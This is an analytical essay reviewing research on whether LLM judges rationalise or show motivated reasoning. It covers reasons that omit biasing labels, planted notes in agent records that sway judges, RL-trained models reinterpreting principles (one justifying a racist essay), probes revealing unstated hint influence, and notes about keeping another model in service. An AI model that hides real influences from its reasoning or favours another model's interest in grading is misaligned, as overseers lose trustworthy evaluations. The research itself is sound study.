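If a prompt asks for the score first, the judge writes its reasons too late for them to change it.

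*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. Four rounds of changes to its instructions, including added steps for checking its reasoning, did not make its scores match the reference scores more often. Wahi then had the judge give its reasons before the score, without changing the scoring criteria, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% (23 repositories) to 51.9% (28). The gain is modest, since the judge had matched 25 with the original instructions. Human engineers had scored only 15 of the repositories, and a model tuned to match their scores supplied the other reference scores.

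According to Wahi, a judge that has already written a score goes on to justify it. In one case, the judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that silently discarded every error, and described the error handling as defensive. This looks like rationalisation, although a judge that mistook the code for good practice would have written the same thing.

But a judge that defends whatever score it has written doesn't favour a particular conclusion. If it had written a 2, it would presumably have criticised the same error handling. This kind of rationalisation requires only a tendency to continue a text consistently, so its presence doesn't show that a directional goal produced the score.

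### Influences that the reasons leave out

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose between pairs of answers to everyday questions and between pairs of short stories. They added false labels about who had written each text, or when. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second answer to 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. No label ever appeared in either model's reasons, which were about qualities such as clarity and completeness.

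The prompt required the choice first and a brief reason second, so the reasons probably could not have affected the choice. It also listed correctness and clarity as criteria for comparing answers. A judge that kept to those criteria in its explanation would leave out the date even if the date had affected its choice.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* reports that in a follow-up with six judges, most still hardly ever mentioned the labels. The two exceptions were Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, which mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their reasons when comparing answers to factual questions. The dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. When the same two judges compared stories, they mentioned the dates 0% and 5% of the time, but their choices shifted nearly as much.

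One possible explanation is that the judges mention an influence only when it would pass as a good reason, as a recent date would for trusting a factual answer but not for preferring a story. People engaged in motivated reasoning similarly look for justifications that would persuade a neutral observer. But the judges had no apparent interest in recent texts winning, and a model that has learned what people usually write in reviews would produce the same pattern.

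Judges may treat some of these influences as evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that inspect the record of an AI agent's work, and planted a short note in the material. A note stating that a particular category was present influenced the judges far more than a note asking them to check for it. The effect was larger when the note was attributed to an expert rather than an earlier LLM judge, and when it used "definitely" rather than "might". A note that named a source but contained no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length. The judges responded to the notes roughly as a trusting person responds to testimony, which doesn't require them to want a particular result.

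In the stakes experiment, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its reasoning before its verdict, so the reasoning could have affected the verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning for signs that the judge had considered the consequences. They report none in 4,560 judgements and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't detect this bias.

The keyword search would have missed a remark such as "this is a critical audit", because "audit" wasn't on the list. The list included some ordinary words, such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Many of the answers described dangerous chemicals and other harms, so a model that reasons about them thousands of times should use one of these words occasionally, even if it ignores the note. A count of zero is therefore surprising, and may mean that the search failed or that some of the reasoning was missing. The detailed results for this judge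 list only about 3,460 verdicts given with a note.

The average shift in DeepSeek-R1's verdicts was only a few points, so in most of the 4,560 judgements the note probably made no difference and there was no influence to mention in the reasoning. A better check would have people read the reasoning only for answers on which the note reliably changes the verdict. Finding no mention of the stakes there still wouldn't distinguish a motive from a habit, since people with a directional goal don't usually mention it either.

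### A model that reinterprets its principles

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, deliberately produced something closer to motivated reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, to recommend one kind of choice. In one task, the model advised people whether to take a reward now or a larger one later, and in the other, whether to take a safe option with a middling outcome or a risky one that might turn out better or worse. They trained a separate model for each of the four preferences.

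Each model then received a list of principles that favoured the opposite of the choice it was trained to make. For example, the model trained to recommend safe options received principles that favoured risk. As training went on, the models followed the principles less often and increasingly argued that the principles supported the choice they had learned. In another task, where training rewarded harmful answers, one model reasoned that writing a racist essay would help society by making people angry enough to fight racism.

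To measure motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate each piece of reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also rated 50 examples from the model trained to prefer immediate rewards. The researcher's and Gemini's ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When they grouped the ratings into low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5), Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

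The most telling result is that the models' reasoning changed direction with their training. If Llama had simply believed that safe options are better, it might have twisted principles that favoured risk but would have had no reason to twist principles that favoured safety. The researchers chose which preference to train, just as the experimenters in the trivia game chose who would be a partner or an opponent. The models also did what Kunda says people do and produced a justification when they could have ignored the principles.

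However, unlike the roles in the trivia game, the rewards in training carried information, because they marked one kind of advice as correct. Training may have given the model a firm belief that safe options are better, and the model may have read the new principles in light of that belief. Each training example also included the model's reasoning, so a model rewarded for recommending the safe option could have learned the usual arguments for safety too, and repeated them when the principles called for something else.

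The prompt may also have contributed. It asked the model what it thought the correct response was before taking it through the principles one by one, so the conclusion came before most of the reasons. When Howe and Carroll left out this step, motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, but less smoothly.

It is also unclear how much the ratings show beyond the fact that the models disobeyed. A model that goes through the principles and then recommends the wrong option will nearly always have misread one of them, whatever the cause. The researchers could check this by having Gemini rate the reasoning of an untrained model that recommends the wrong option because it is confused. If that reasoning also scored 4 or 5, the scale would mainly be detecting bad arguments for wrong answers.

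These models give advice rather than grades, but a judge trained by reinforcement learning is in a similar position, because its training rewards certain verdicts and its users may later supply different criteria. Researchers could train one judge to prefer long programs and another to prefer short ones, then give each a rubric that favours the opposite. If the first judge began to argue that a 900-line program was concise for what it did, and the second that a 20-line program was thorough, the result would carry over to graders.

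### Signs before the reasoning starts

Even when a model writes its reasons first, its answer may be more or less settled before it starts writing. Researchers have looked for signs of this in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of its network produces as it processes text. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "true" or "false", from these activations. They train it on many labelled examples and then test it on new ones.

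In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes on three small models that answered multiple-choice questions. They asked each question once without a hint and once per option with a hint favouring that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer planted in the model's own earlier turn, or a tag in the question's metadata. If the model switched to the hinted option, they labelled the response "motivated". For the expert and metadata hints, they left out responses that mentioned the hint.

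Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe could predict to some extent whether the model would switch, with an AUC between 65% and 82%. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen response that switched than to one that didn't, so guessing would give 50%. After the reasoning, a probe predicted whether a model that chose the hinted option would have chosen it without the hint. It did this better than GPT-5-nano, a language model given the full reasoning, though by a smaller margin for Llama than for the other two models.

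Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could identify which option the hint had favoured. When Qwen-3-8B was given an expert's hint, a probe on one of its middle layers was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell to near chance midway through and rose to 95% at the end. They think this suggests that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

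This is good evidence that the written reasoning can leave out an influence that is detectable inside the model, and some evidence that the outcome is partly settled in advance. It is much weaker evidence of a motive. The label "motivated" means only that a hint changed the answer, and an expert's opinion is a sensible reason to change an answer. The models were also more likely to change their answers on common-sense questions than on algebra, presumably because they were less sure of them. The early probe could therefore do fairly well just by detecting uncertainty.

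To find a motive this way, researchers would need to replace the hint with an interest. They could use the coin-toss notes about keeping another model in service and label each of a judge's responses by whether the notes changed the verdict.

### Did the judge know better?

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 open-weight graders, most of them LLM judges and nine of them reward models. One of their benchmarks consists of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The table shows how often different methods agreed with human labels on these pairs. For methods that use a judge, the figures are averages over 50 LLM judges.

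| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| The judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers | 0.456 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| A probe on the judges' activations | 0.846 |
| A probe after removing the influence of length and eight other surface features | 0.686 |
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The judges did worse than chance, while a probe on the same judges' activations was right nearly 85% of the time. Much of the probe's success could come from length, because the shorter answer is usually better on these pairs. But the probe still reached 0.686 without length and the other surface features, compared with 0.507 for shuffled labels. So the activations contain information about which answer people prefer, and the verdicts don't reflect it.

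The probe's results don't show that the judges knew the right answer and gave the wrong one, because the probe learned from human labels that the judges never saw. A judge's activations may contain all the information needed to recognise the better answer, even if the judge never combined that information. Similarly, a doctor who has read hundreds of diaries about what people eat and how they sleep might diagnose an illness from a woman's diary without her knowing she was ill.

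Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can recover the information, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information in reaching its verdict. They establish the first two and leave the third open.

One experiment counts against the idea that the judges had information about which answer was better but a bias kept them from using it. The researchers found a direction in each judge's activations that corresponded to length, and removing it eliminated the judge's bias toward long answers. If that bias had been overriding better information, removing it should have improved the verdicts, but their agreement with human labels stayed the same.

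The gap between activations and verdicts also depends on the task. When judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probe did no better than the judges' own scores. Reward models had a gap too, with activations in a middle layer tracking human preferences more closely than the final score did. Since a reward model writes no reasons, such a gap doesn't require rationalisation.

Even if a judge worked out which answer was better and then chose the other, that would not be typical motivated reasoning. The people in Kunda's review believed the conclusions they had argued themselves into. Such a judge would be more like a barrister who privately thinks her client is guilty.

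### Do internal findings need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking inside a model can't tell us which mental states it has unless we also study how it behaves in many different situations. Their example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. Someone packing for a trip may accept that it will rain, and bring a coat, while believing that it probably won't. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, but belief should depend only on the evidence. Either state would affect what she does next, so a probe might succeed equally well with either. To tell them apart, we would have to change the stakes and see whether the state changed.

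A probe might find a state in an AI judge that corresponds to "this answer is safe". The judge may believe that the answer is safe, or it may be treating it as safe because a false alarm would do harm. The probe can't distinguish these possibilities if its training data never varied how harmful a false alarm would be.

Friedman and Duede also warn that researchers tend to find the concepts they look for. In work on a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, researchers got very different results when they classified the squares by colour than when they classified them by whose turn it was. Similarly, a probe trained to detect "my own essay" in a judge might be detecting "familiar wording", because the two nearly always occur together.

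One reply is that researchers have complete access to the internals of language models, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out. Little showed that behaviour in an experiment that only varies the evidence may not be enough to distinguish a motive from a different prior. Two AI judges can also behave identically but work differently inside. Researchers can edit a judge's activations and observe the effects, which they can't do with a person.

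Friedman and Duede could accept most of this, because they claim only that internal research is not the largest part of the explanation, not that it is useless. We also learn from editing a judge's activations only by watching what the judge does afterwards. Behaviour has to come first in at least one respect, because a probe needs labels, and the labels for something like a motive come from behaviour. Mirtaheri and Belkin had to run their models with and without hints before they could train a probe.

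### What to look for inside a grader

The deflationary reading predicts that a grader's biases have separate causes. Mukherjee and Sitaram's results on position and length fit this prediction fairly well. For position, a small set of network components carried much of the bias, and switching them off reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for components chosen at random. For length, removing one direction from the activations was enough. But few people would have called either bias motivated.

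Self-preference is a better test case. Deflationists should expect to find something like a direction for familiar wording, and that removing it would reduce self-preference even when a high score would harm the judge's own essay. They should also expect that removing whatever represents the verdict's consequences would make little difference.

Functionalists should expect a state that represents which verdict serves the judge's interest, and that affects the verdict because it represents this. Researchers could look for it with the four notes about removal and continued service. Suppose, as in the earlier example, a judge has an average shift of −3 and an M of −2 (the part that follows the other model's interest). If removing some state brings M to 0 and leaves the average at −3, the state mediated the judge's response to the interest. If the average goes to 0 and M stays at −2, the state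 mediated only a general reaction to being told about consequences.

A state that passed this test might still only adjust the score. To resemble a human motive, it should also affect the judge's reasons. For example, a judge that writes its reasons before its score might list one flaw in an answer when failing it would get the other model removed, but four flaws in the same answer when failing it would keep that model in service. If researchers then remove the state, the judge should list the same flaws in both cases. The effect should also carry over to tasks that researchers didn't use to find the state, just as we would expect someone who wants to win at trivia to want to win at tennis too.
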